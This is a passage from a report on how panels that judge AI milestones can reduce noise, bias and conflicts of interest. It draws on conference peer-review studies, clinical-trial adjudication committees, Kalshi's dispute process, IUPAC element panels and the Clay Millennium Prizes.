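Beygelzimer and colleagues then showed the people who had overseen the disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48 percent of the replies, these overseers said the paper was borderline, in 45 percent they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee was right. Some disputes had a factual cause, such as an incorrect proof that only one committee had noticed.

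The two committees agreed much less on a rarer judgment, which was whether to flag a paper for ethical review. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers had been unsure what deserved a flag. A panel that has to decide whether an AI incident was "a serious warning sign" could have the same difficulty.

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that quality as all reviewers saw it contributed 1.28 to the variance of the 2014 scores, differences in severity (level noise) contributed 0.24, and each reviewer's particular view of a paper contributed 1.27. The last figure combines pattern and occasion noise, since nobody reviewed the same paper twice. It is about five times as large as level noise, so correcting for severe reviewers would have removed only a small part of the disagreement.

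Higher scores didn't predict influence well either. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later for accepted papers, though they did find one for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but these findings suggest that a panel may be more trustworthy when it rejects a weak claim than when it ranks several strong ones.

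Agreement among journal reviewers is also low. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average ICC of 0.34 and an average kappa of 0.17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and giving them more weight lowers the average ICC to 0.23.

Reliability can also fall without the judges getting worse. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) estimates that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.22 for 2025 and 0.19 for 2027. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before, but the papers became more alike, with fewer clear successes and more near the threshold. The same judges will look less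 reliable on a set of close calls, which is what an AI panel should expect to receive.

### The arithmetic of panel size

When a panel averages its members' scores, the real differences between cases remain while the members' separate errors shrink. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k independent judges has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

An r of 0.3 is a realistic starting point, close to the average that Bornmann and colleagues found. The 2014 NeurIPS experiment also supports it, although Cortes and Lawrence give a higher figure. Their variances imply a reliability of 0.50 for one reviewer after correcting for severity, which they consider consistent with the 0.55 correlation between the two committees' average scores. But each committee had at least three reviewers per paper, and if single reviewers had a reliability of 0.50, averages of three should have correlated at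 0.75. A correlation of 0.55 between averages of three implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer.

A likely reason for the gap is that reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, so their agreement made them look more reliable than they were. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) warns of this problem in ICLR's published scores, which reviewers finalise after seeing one another's opinions.

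The table shows how much adding judges can help. The second column uses the formula with r = 0.3. The other two are for yes-or-no votes by judges who are each right 80 percent of the time. In the last column, all the judges make the same misreading in 10 percent of cases and err independently in the rest.

| Judges | Reliability of the average score | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, some shared errors |
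|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 0.79 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Going from five judges to nine removes about two thirds of the remaining mistakes when errors are independent, but adds less than one percentage point of accuracy with the shared misreading, which limits panels of any size to 90 percent. Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a case is so misleading that each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of nine will be right only 27 percent of the time.

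A similar calculation applies to probabilities. Suppose that 5 percent was the justified forecast in the blackout example, where the two forecasts were 5 and 20 percent. A panel then picks the wrong forecaster if its estimate exceeds the midpoint, 12.5 percent. If panelists' estimates are unbiased but have a standard deviation of 15 points, one panelist would pick the wrong forecaster about 31 percent of the time. The average of three would be wrong 19 percent of the time, the average of five 13 percent, and the average of nine 7 percent. If hindsight has raised everyone's estimate by ten points, the panel will usually pick the wrong forecaster, and a larger panel will do so more often.

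Studies of conferences also find diminishing returns from adding reviewers. Huang simulated pairs of committees for ICLR 2025 and found that they would disagree on 30.3 percent of papers with two reviewers each, 26.7 percent with three and 24.2 percent with four. The true figures may be higher, since the same method underestimated disagreement at NeurIPS 2021. Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that raising the number of reviews per paper from about 3.1 to 3.9 at ICLR 2027 would take about fifty working years, but would increase the share of accepted papers that belonged among the best 32 percent only from 58.5 to 60.8 percent.

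For a panel with one important question, four extra members might add only a few months' work in total. Five members seem a sensible minimum, and nine are worth paying for if the organisers can find nine people who don't all share a background. Beyond that, the money is probably better spent on reducing shared errors, for instance by adding a specialist from another field or having someone check the evidence file for gaps. For a long list of routine questions, three judges could decide each case and call in more when they disagree.

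Organisers who have ten qualified people could also split them into two panels of five that don't communicate, instead of forming one panel of ten. They could still average all ten answers, and they would learn whether the two panels agree. If the panels disagree, the organisers should express less confidence in the published verdict.

### Independent votes and discussion

The arithmetic assumes that judges' errors are independent, which favours having them work alone. But discussion lets panelists share what only some of them know. If one notices that a company's benchmark result relied on leaked test questions, the others need to hear about it. Similarly, the NeurIPS reviewers who missed an incorrect proof would have benefited from talking to those who found it.

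Discussion can do this without making verdicts more consistent overall. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and at 0.586 after authors had replied and reviewers had conferred. If the exchanges had moved both committees much closer to the truth, their scores should also have moved closer to each other. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Fogelholm and colleagues, which found that panel discussion didn't make reviews of medical grant proposals more reliable.

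Members of the same committee come to agree more after discussion, which can give a false impression of progress. Among papers that reached a decision at ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 before rebuttal and discussion to 0.33 afterwards. Arbuzov and colleagues tested how much of this increase could occur without reviewers learning anything. They simulated random changes to reviewers' scores, following the pattern of real changes by reviewers who had started with the same score and differed from their colleagues by a similar amount. The correlation rose to 0.26, which reproduced about 60 percent of the real increase. Meanwhile, the share of selected papers that deserved a place fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent.

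The simulation shows that growing agreement among reviewers is poor evidence that they are becoming more accurate. It doesn't prove that the real discussions did harm, because it left out whatever reviewers learned from them.

The pressure to agree doesn't seem to come mainly from whoever speaks first. Huang describes a large randomised trial by Stelmakh and colleagues that found no evidence that the first speaker had an outsized influence on the result. Huang also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that reviewers' final scores at a language-technology conference depended largely on their initial scores and how far these were from other reviewers' scores. Hiding reviewers' scores from one another may therefore achieve more than a rule about who speaks first.

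All of these studies concern the quality of research papers, on which informed people can reasonably differ. Discussion might help more when a panel has to establish facts from a long file, though the experiments with debating language models gave no reason to expect it. Until someone tests panels on questions like those about AI milestones, organisers can get most of the benefit of discussion while limiting the pressure to conform. A panel could work in this order:

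1. Each panelist reads the file alone and writes down a probability from 0 to 100, the main reasons for it, and the evidence that would change it. Nobody discusses the case before everyone has finished.
2. A staff member circulates the reasons without names or numbers. Panelists add missing documents, correct factual errors and point out where they have read a term differently. They can meet to discuss these points, but they don't reveal their probabilities.
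3. Each panelist votes again in private and explains any large change. The panel's verdict is the median of these second answers, or whatever other rule the charter has fixed.
4. The panel publishes both sets of answers with the reasons, so that readers can see how far the members disagreed and what changed their minds.

The first step deliberately uses a fine scale. ICLR cut its rating scale from six levels to four for 2027. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that, with three reviews per paper, 21 percent of papers would have an average score exactly at the acceptance cutoff, so the scores could not separate them. A panel that allows only "yes", "probably", "probably not" and "no" loses similar information.

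Publishing both rounds of answers lets readers judge whether the panelists learned something or just conformed. Suppose five panelists answer 10, 15, 20, 70 and 75 percent in the first round, and 20, 20, 20, 25 and 30 percent in the second. The median is 20 percent both times, but the spread narrows. If the two high estimates fell because someone showed that a key demonstration was faked, the second round deserves more trust. If nobody can point to a new fact or argument, the first round better shows how uncertain the panel was.

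The first round also splits into two camps, which often means that panelists are interpreting the question differently. Perhaps three think the system had to work without any human help, while the other two would allow a manager to approve its spending. The panel should then settle the question's meaning under the charter's rules and vote again. If the charter doesn't settle it, the panel should publish a separate probability for each interpretation, because a single median would hide the reason for the disagreement.

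## Keeping panelists independent and accountable

Panelists who vote alone and in private can still share a bias if they have the same interests. The people who know most about AI often work for the companies that build it, own shares in them, have bet on the question or have published forecasts that the verdict could prove wrong. Excluding all of them would avoid these conflicts but could make the panel easier to mislead, because it takes technical experience to tell whether a demonstration was genuine or whether test questions had leaked into a model's training data.

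Suppose outsiders are each right 75 percent of the time, and insiders with no stake in the case 85 percent. If their errors are independent, a majority of five outsiders is right 90 percent of the time and a majority of five insiders 97 percent. But suppose a shared interest sometimes decides all the insiders' votes, and their verdict is then right only half the time. The insiders are still the better panel unless this happens in more than about 16 percent of cases. A shared interest would probably decide the vote less often than that on routine questions, but perhaps not on whether a company has built AGI when billions of dollars depend on the answer.

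### Interests and remedies

Different interests need different remedies, and none of the remedies is complete.

| Interest | Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Works for an AI company | No vote on cases about that company or its rivals, but may serve as a technical adviser | Most important cases affect every large company |
| Owns shares or options | Sell them before appointment, or step aside | Employees of private companies often can't sell |
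| Has bet on the question | A ban on betting until the verdict is public, covering close family | Hard to check unless the bets are on a public ledger |
| Has published a forecast | Disclosure, and a panel with a balance of views | Nearly every expert has published one |
| Relies on a company for grants or early access to models | Disclosure, and a limit on payments | A panelist may fear losing access even if nobody threatens it |

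Disclosure takes little effort and should cover everything in the table, but it warns readers about an interest without removing it. If a panelist owns $2 million of shares in a company and a favourable verdict would raise the share price by 1 percent, she gains $20,000, four times what each judge in the Rootclaim debate earned.

A charter also has to define which interests disqualify someone. The prediction market Kalshi offers a model in its rulebook's test for independent directors. Under the November 2024 version, a director fails if she has worked for the company within the past year, or if she or her firm receives more than $100,000 a year from it for legal, accounting or consulting work. Her immediate family's ties count as hers, and the board has to repeat the check at least annually. The idea is good, but the limits are generous. A consultant earning $90,000 a year wouldn't automatically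 fail, and an AI researcher could leave a laboratory and qualify a year later while still hoping to return.

Recusal, a panelist's withdrawal from a case because of an interest in it, works best if someone else can order it, since people tend to think they are fair. It also requires substitutes, because if each of five panelists has a 30 percent chance of a conflict in a given case, all five can sit in only 17 percent of cases.

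If a panel is balanced with two committed optimists and two committed sceptics whose votes always cancel out, the fifth member decides alone, and the panel is no more reliable than that person. The committee for the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, with one member from each side and a third in the middle, has this problem. Organisers could instead list twenty qualified people and let each side strike out five. Neither side would then have its own representative, and both could remove the people they trusted least.

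A panel can use insiders' knowledge by appointing technical advisers who have no vote, but an adviser who explains a benchmark can still influence the verdict by leaving things out. The panel should hear from advisers at rival companies, put its questions in writing and publish the answers.

### Who pays for a test and who marks it

Rules that cover only panelists would not have applied to a well-known conflict of interest in AI testing. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December it disclosed that OpenAI had funded the work, the same day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2 percent. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known who was paying.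 Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and admitted that it should have been more open.

When Epoch tested the public version of o3 on FrontierMath in April 2025, it solved about 10 percent of the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power or a different selection of problems. But a forecaster who relied on FrontierMath in November 2024 couldn't have known that one of the companies being tested had paid for the benchmark.

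Hard benchmarks are expensive and AI companies have good reason to want them, so refusing their money wouldn't necessarily have been better. Organisers should require everyone who writes a test, pays for it or compiles the evidence file to declare their interests before anyone makes a forecast. They should also withhold some of the problems from the funder, as Epoch arranged to do.

At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, the contest's own coordinators graded Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI engaged three former medallists, who had to agree on each score. Both systems got full marks on five of the six problems, for a total of 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. If a stricter grader had an independent 5 percent chance of taking a point off each of the five solutions, either system would have had a 23 percent chance of dropping to silver.

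Thang Luong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that OpenAI's graders didn't have the official marking guidelines, which aren't public. Luong worked for a competitor, but the objection is sound. However, OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could look for mistakes. This protects well against a false claim to have solved a problem, but less well against a generous mark. A panel deciding whether AI could solve Olympiad problems in 2025 could reasonably accept both results, but one deciding whether a system had earned a gold medal should give Google's result more weight.

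A company can pay for grading without choosing the graders. The contest could appoint them and mix the machine's proofs with students' scripts, so that the graders don't know which are which.

### How clinical trials blind their judges

Medical researchers have the most experience with this kind of blinding. It isn't always clear whether a patient in a drug trial has had a heart attack, and a doctor who knows the patient received the new drug may unintentionally interpret a doubtful case in the drug's favour. Many trials therefore send possible events to an adjudication committee whose members don't know which treatment each patient received. According to *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial’s safety results*, more than 80 percent of cardiovascular trials have such a process.

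The details vary, but the work usually goes as follows.

1. Doctors at each hospital report possible events. In the studies covered by *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, researchers also searched the trial databases for events that the doctors might have missed.
2. Staff collect the patient's records and remove anything that would reveal the treatment. The protocol *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* includes this step.
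3. Two committee members judge the case separately, using a written manual. In *Validity of Danish register diagnoses of myocardial infarction and stroke against experts*, staff chose the two at random from a committee of four, and either could ask for more records.
4. If the two disagree, others join them. The Danish committee sent the case to all four members, who met to reach a consensus. The committee in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial* asked a third cardiologist about disputed heart cases and held a panel meeting if that didn't settle them. The ATTACK protocol leaves the decision to the chair.

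Blinded judges still make mistakes, but their mistakes are more likely to fall equally on treated and untreated patients. Suppose 10 percent of untreated patients and 8 percent of treated patients have heart attacks, so the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. If a blinded committee misses one heart attack in five, it will count 8 and 6.4 percent, still a reduction of a fifth. If judges who know which patients were treated miss one in five only among those patients, they will count 10 and 6.4 percent, and the drug will seem to cut the risk by more than a third. *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials* (Kahan, Feagan and Jairath, 2017) assumes equal error rates when it compares ways of organising a committee, and notes that there is little consensus on which is best.

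### Whether the committees change the results

On average, the committees seem to change a trial's estimated treatment effect very little. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* cites a 2016 review of 47 trials that compared the treatment effects based on committees' verdicts with those based on local investigators' verdicts. The ratio between the two was 1.00, with a 95 percent interval from 0.97 to 1.04. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* describes a trial of a stomach cancer drug in which local doctors and central reviewers disagreed about only eight of 147 patients. With the drug, the cancer progressed at 0.39 times the placebo rate according to the local doctors and 0.40 times according to the central reviewers.

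These results give fair reason to doubt that a second group of experts is always worth its cost. They are much weaker evidence against blinding, because in many trials, including the stomach cancer one, the local doctors didn't know which treatment patients received either. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* notes that committees may matter most when local investigators know the treatment and events are easy to misclassify. Judges of AI milestones will usually work under similar conditions.

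Trials in which everyone knows the treatment are therefore a closer comparison. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local investigators and central reviewers differed slightly on how long patients lived without their cancer progressing, but found no evidence that they differed on how many tumours responded to treatment. Of the reports that said both groups had judged an outcome, only about half gave both sets of results, so larger differences may have gone unpublished.

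An average also hides individual trials in which the committee mattered. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* found that treatment effects based on committees' and local investigators' verdicts were similar for cardiovascular deaths but varied more for heart failure hospital stays, which are harder to classify. In one trial, PARAGON-HF, the result was borderline under the committee's verdicts and nominally positive under the local investigators'. It was also positive when experts rejudged the cases by a less strict standard, based on how probable each event was.

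The committee in a trial like PARAGON-HF checks events that doctors have reported, so it is good at removing false ones but may also reject real ones with incomplete records. An AI panel that demands full documentation will likewise reject real events when companies keep their records secret. A panel that rules only once on AGI also can't tolerate individual errors the way a trial can when they balance out over thousands of patients.

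### What an AI panel can hide

Organisers can often hide who made each forecast from panelists, even when the outcome is too famous to hide. A panel estimating a justified probability will find other people's forecasts in its evidence file, but staff can replace the names with letters. The panel writes down its estimate before staff calculate the scores. This prevents panelists from deliberately helping a friend, though a biased estimate can still produce the wrong ranking.

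Staff can also hide from panelists who stands to gain from the verdict. Panelists don't need to know who has bet on the question, or that a contract between two companies depends on the verdict. Panelists should disclose their own interests to an officer outside the panel, who can order a recusal without telling the other panelists why. When the panel compares AI systems, staff can remove the makers' names from the reports and recordings.

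Such blinding will often be imperfect. The protocol for *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol* says that its blinded committee could work out a patient's group from the medical record in most cases. Likewise, anyone who follows AI debates may recognise a well-known forecaster's arguments, and perhaps only one company could have built a particular system. Staff can make the forecaster harder to recognise by summarising the arguments in plain language, though a summary can lose something important.

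Organisers can also test the blinding by asking each panelist, after the vote, to guess whether each of 20 anonymous forecasts came from an optimist or a sceptic. If half came from each camp, someone guessing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. A panelist who did that well could probably tell the camps apart, although she might have inferred them from the forecasts themselves. The report should include the number of panelists who got 15 or more right.

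### Kalshi's Outcome Review Committee

Kalshi's own staff settle most of its markets, but the company can refer a doubtful case to its Outcome Review Committee. Under the 2024 rulebook, the committee has three members, at least two of whom must be independent directors by the test above. A separate committee of only independent directors appoints the three members for a year at a time. Members may not discuss or vote on a case in which they have an interest.

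The Outcome Review Committee has 24 hours to decide and full discretion. Its decisions are final, and even Kalshi's board can't overrule them. But traders can't require Kalshi to refer a case to the committee, and the rules don't require the committee to give reasons. A trader whom Kalshi accuses of misconduct has far more protection, including a hearing, the right to question witnesses, written findings and an appeal.

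Kalshi says it is neutral because it earns fees on trades and has no financial stake in whether the answer is yes or no. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* adds that the company follows each contract's published rules and sources. Kota says this system is fast and clearly accountable, since one regulated company is responsible for the result, but notes that traders have to trust that company.

The defence is reasonable for an ordinary market but incomplete. The rulebook lets a Kalshi affiliate trade on the exchange for profit, with money from the holding company that owns both. The affiliate has to keep separate staff systems and is not allowed to see confidential information about settlements, but the two companies can share directors. Kalshi also has a financial stake in whether it corrects a mistake, because paying the right side after paying the wrong one can be expensive.

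Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, reports that in January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. People who had correctly bet on the San Francisco 49ers at first got back only their stakes. Kalshi paid them in full after a journalist's reports about the error drew more than a million views. Shepstone found no independent appeal, and quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's complaint that the process "functions entirely within Kalshi's corporate structure".

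Another dispute, over Kalshi's market on whether Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by certain dates, reached a court. After Khamenei died, the company cited an exception for deaths and settled at the last price before his death, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash*. In *Golan v Kalshi complaint* (2026), a trader with 1,436 yes contracts alleges that he received $416 instead of $1,436, that Kalshi hadn't disclosed the exception clearly, and that its explanations contradicted one another. An exception for deaths is easy to defend because it stops people from profiting from an assassination. But a short written decision giving the rule, the price and when that price was recorded would have answered much of the complaint about contradictory explanations.

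On 2 March Kalshi filed an amendment that put the exception into its general rulebook and allowed the Outcome Review Committee to set a fair value if necessary. That should make future cases more predictable, but it also gives more power to a committee that does not have to explain its decisions.

### Reasons, dissents, appeals and audits

Written reasons are the most useful form of accountability for a panel with one important case. They let outsiders find a factual mistake or see that the panel read a term in an unexpected way. They don't prove that the panel reasoned well, since people can write a good justification for a decision they made on other grounds. In Chang and colleagues' tournament, the more persuasive group was less accurate.

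Dissents show readers how close the case was and preserve an argument that may look better later. If two of five panelists think a system needed too much human help to qualify, a forecaster can use their reasoning on the next question. Signing dissents discourages careless objections but makes dissenters easy to target.

Appeals can correct a particular mistake, but rehearing cases in full may not make verdicts more accurate overall. Suppose the first panel and the appeal panel are each right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. If the losing side always appeals and the second verdict replaces the first, 18 percent of verdicts will change, but half of those will change from right to wrong, so accuracy stays at 90 percent. If a third such panel decides the cases on which the first two disagree, accuracy rises to about 97 percent. The gain is smaller if the panels tend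 to make the same mistakes.

A charter could therefore limit appeals to three grounds: a factual error that could have changed the result, an interest a panelist failed to disclose, or a departure from the charter. Disagreeing with the panel's judgment would not be enough. The appeal panel should have different members, and the organisers shouldn't be able to block a case, as Kalshi can.

Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone has a reason to contest. An audit can find others by giving a random sample of cases to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdicts. Suppose the first panel has decided 400 cases and the second disagrees on five of a sample of 50. The estimated disagreement rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 3 to 22 percent. If the panels are equally good and their errors are independent, each is wrong about 5 percent of the time. The audit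 will miss errors that both panels make, so some of the auditors should come from a different field than the first panel.

Audits suit a platform with hundreds of AI questions, where auditors can check a sample of the verdicts. A single verdict on AGI can't be sampled, so the closest substitute is to have two panels judge the case separately from the start.

### Publicity and pressure

The main objection to this openness is that it exposes panelists to pressure. An academic who votes that a company's system falls short of AGI might lose research funding or early access to its models, and angry bettors might harass her. Signed votes also make bribery easier, because the briber can check how the panelist voted, which a secret ballot would prevent.

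But secrecy protects dishonest panelists too. Reporters discovered how often UMA's voters had bets on the cases they were deciding because the votes were public. If nobody can match panelists' votes to their shares, a pattern of self-interested voting will go unnoticed.

Organisers can release different parts of the record at different times. They should publish the panelists' names and interests before the case begins, so that people can object in time. They should publish the reasons and the vote split with the verdict. Individual probabilities can appear under labels such as "panelist A". An outside auditor should receive the signed votes immediately and check them against the declared interests. The public could see the signed votes after perhaps five years. On a panel of five, colleagues may still recognise who wrote what, so a staff member should draft the reasons for both sides in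 the same style.

Delaying the release of signed votes makes it harder for a briber to check that a panelist voted as agreed, but he could still withhold payment until the release. If the stakes make that a serious risk, the signed votes should stay with the auditor permanently. Readers would then depend on the auditor to detect a conflict, so neither the organisers nor any company affected by the verdict should choose or pay the auditor.

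## Choosing successors over decades

Rules about recusal, written reasons and signed votes work only while somebody is there to enforce them. A researcher who joins a panel at 50 in 2026 will be 80 when a question about 2056 is due to be judged, and the organisation that appointed her may have closed by then. A charter for such a question has to specify how the panel replaces its members, and who acts if nobody is left to replace them.

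Successors need two qualities that are hard to combine. They should understand the question as forecasters did when they made their forecasts, which is a reason to let the existing members choose them. They should also be able to notice the first panel's mistakes, which is a reason to bring in people who owe that panel nothing.

### Five ways to fill a seat

| Method | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
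| A host institution appoints members, as the NBER's president does | Someone is clearly responsible for each vacancy | The panel depends on the host's leaders and money |
| Members choose their successors | Newcomers learn the earlier reading from people who used it | Members tend to pick people who agree with them |
| Staggered terms | Newcomers always join experienced colleagues | Someone still has to choose the newcomers |
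| A lottery among qualified people | Nobody can pack the panel | Whoever defines "qualified" has a lot of power |
| A new panel when the question falls due | Nobody has to keep a panel together for decades | No member may remember what the question meant |

Suppose the first five panelists split three to two in favour of a strict reading of "without human help", and experts in general split 60 to 40 the same way. If the majority fills every vacancy with someone who shares its view, the panel will be unanimous once the two dissenters have left, even if nobody has offered a new argument. The panel's rulings would then hide a real disagreement among experts. If a lottery fills all five seats instead, there is a 32 percent chance that the looser reading will have a majority, so forecasters would have to guess who will be drawn. With nine seats the chance is still 27 percent. The first panel can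 reduce both problems by ruling on the phrase in writing before anyone leaves.

Staggered terms suit a panel that hears cases every year. With five members, ten-year terms and one vacancy every two years, a newcomer always joins four people who have served two to eight years. But the panel would need 15 new appointments over 30 years, which is a lot of work for a single verdict in 2056. For a one-off question, it makes more sense to form a panel near the deadline, provided somebody has looked after the criteria and the evidence.

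### New judges for new elements

The international unions of chemistry and physics, IUPAC and IUPAP, have long formed panels when they need them. Laboratories make the heaviest elements a few atoms at a time, and the atoms often decay very quickly, so rival teams can argue for years about who made an element first.

The unions' first attempt to settle such a dispute failed. In 1974 they appointed nine experts, three from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and three from other countries, to consider American and Soviet claims to elements 104 and 105. Wapstra (1991) reports in *Criteria that must be satisfied* that this committee never met as a group or issued a report. When the unions tried again in the 1980s, they chose nobody from the countries with the main laboratories, which by then included West Germany. The new Transfermium Working Group visited all three laboratories and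 published its criteria in 1991, before any rulings.

The group concluded that no list of criteria could cover every case. It described what each kind of evidence could establish, tested its draft on old, mostly undisputed cases, and left the decision to "neutral" physicists and chemists who would consult specialists. Its members also thought it unfair to hold old claims to modern standards "without regard for the circumstances of the times".

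The laboratories had discussed the criteria in advance but still criticised the group's rulings on elements 101 to 109. The unions didn't settle the names until 1997. Later panels, called joint working parties, applied the 1991 criteria to elements 110 to 118. Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues (2020) report in *On the discovery of new elements* that the laboratories accepted these decisions, although scientists debated some details of the report on elements 113, 115 and 117.

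The later panels were appointed separately but shared members. None of the four people who started work in 1999 had belonged to the Transfermium group, but four of the six members of the panel that began in 2005 had judged elements before, as had three of the five on the panel that began in 2012. P. J. Karol served on every panel from 1999 to 2016. Their record therefore supports overlapping membership more than it supports appointing an entirely new panel each time.

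By 2016 newer methods were replacing the ones the criteria were based on. The unions decided to revise the criteria before anyone made another claim, so that nobody could know whom a change would help. The six people who revised them included scientists from laboratories that make new elements. The unions bar a claimant laboratory's staff from the working parties that judge claims, but not from this group, because it judged none. An AI panel could likewise ask AI companies' researchers to help write the criteria early on but exclude them from the verdict.

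Each union will nominate three of the six members of future working parties, so neither can choose the whole panel. Two to four referees will review the draft report, and anyone can comment on the provisional version for five months before the unions' presidents decide whether to make it final.

Some of this would be hard to transfer to AI. A panel that excluded every country with a leading AI company would lose its American and Chinese members, and with them much of the world's expertise. Another laboratory can often reproduce an experiment on a new element, but an AI panel may have no way to rerun the system.

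### The Clay prizes

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private American foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems. The offer had no deadline, so the founders were writing rules for judges they might never meet. In *The Millennium Grand Challenge in Mathematics*, Arthur Jaffe, the institute's first president, describes the main safeguards. A solution had to appear in a publication and then wait two years before the institute would ask experts about it. Jaffe recognised that an author might not publish in a journal, or that journals might lower their standards, and left such cases to a future scientific advisory board.

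In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, only as online preprints. Other mathematicians checked it so thoroughly that the Clay Mathematics Institute's board changed its formal requirements, according to The Hindu (2010). According to the EMS Newsletter (2010), the advisory board appointed five mathematicians to consider whether the proof was correct and who deserved credit. They recommended an award, the advisory board agreed, and the directors made the final decision. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010) announced the prize about seven years after the last preprint.

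Two of the five, Simon Donaldson and Andrew Wiles, also sat on the six-member advisory board, so in the second stage they were partly reviewing their own advice. Perelman refused the money. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose earlier work he considered important to the proof.

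The Perelman case is a good argument for letting later judges adapt the rules. Under a literal reading, Perelman would have missed the prize for a proof that mathematicians accepted, only because of where he had posted it. But the board changed the requirements when it already knew who would benefit. This did little harm because the proof was sound, whereas the same change in a dispute over an AI milestone would look like favouritism.

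The Clay Mathematics Institute's directors adopted revised rules for the Millennium Prizes in 2018. Under the *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution still needs publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. If the institute then thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area. The institute can relax the publication conditions if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, and it can change any rule at its sole discretion. It gives claimants no explanation and normally keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. Future advisers can presumably read the old files, but outsiders can't use them to predict the next ruling.

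The founding directors of the Clay Mathematics Institute elected their scientific advisers "without limit of time". Of the original four advisers, only Wiles is still on the institute's *Who's Who* page in 2026. The final decision has stayed with the donor's family, the Clays, who hold all four directorships.

### Navier–Stokes and the two-year wait

The rules must now cover a case that the founders probably did not foresee. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down. The institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI proved the two that amount to a disproof, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Under the 2018 rules, either a proof or a disproof can win the prize.

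OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The process could still go ahead, because the institute doesn't accept submissions and follows the field itself. Even if the institute counted OpenAI's own release as a qualifying publication, it could not appoint a committee before September 2028. If it required publication in a journal, and a journal published the proof in mid-2027, the earliest date would be mid-2029.

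The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that the institute's process was "deliberately unhurried". In December the institute responded to a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven problems. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledges that the rules date from a time when computer checking was much less developed, but says their principles still hold. Those principles concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

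The computer check of the Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours, so the two-year wait is no longer needed to find errors. People still have to confirm that the computer checked the right statement, but that is a much smaller job. The institute now keeps the wait mainly for its other purpose, which is to give mathematicians time to understand a solution. This is a reasonable reading of the rules. Still, few people who in 2000 forecast the date of an award would have expected a correct proof to exist for years before anyone properly understood it.

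The dispute over credit also raises a question the rules don't settle. They let the institute share a prize with people whose earlier published insights were crucial, but that provision doesn't mention unpublished work. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had kept unpublished drafts of related work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic in OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on them. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The current advisers will have to decide whether unpublished work counts.

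### An AGI question without its author

The creator of Manifold's market *Will we get AGI before 2026?* described AGI as a system that could do any intellectual task a person can, including learning quickly and from experience, then deleted the account with no successor planned. The market's page listed 25 markets with the same criteria, the last about AGI before 2048. The Kapor–Kurzweil rules provide for an absent party, but these markets had nobody to answer traders' questions.

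Manifold's moderators had to choose a definition. By April 2025 one of them had suggested copying a Manifold question about a demanding Turing test, using either of two Metaculus questions, or asking whether AI could do everything a remote worker does. Traders objected that none of these required learning from experience. One had bet on no because a Turing test seemed a poor criterion. Another suggested cancelling the markets, but a third replied that this would take back profits years after people had earned them.

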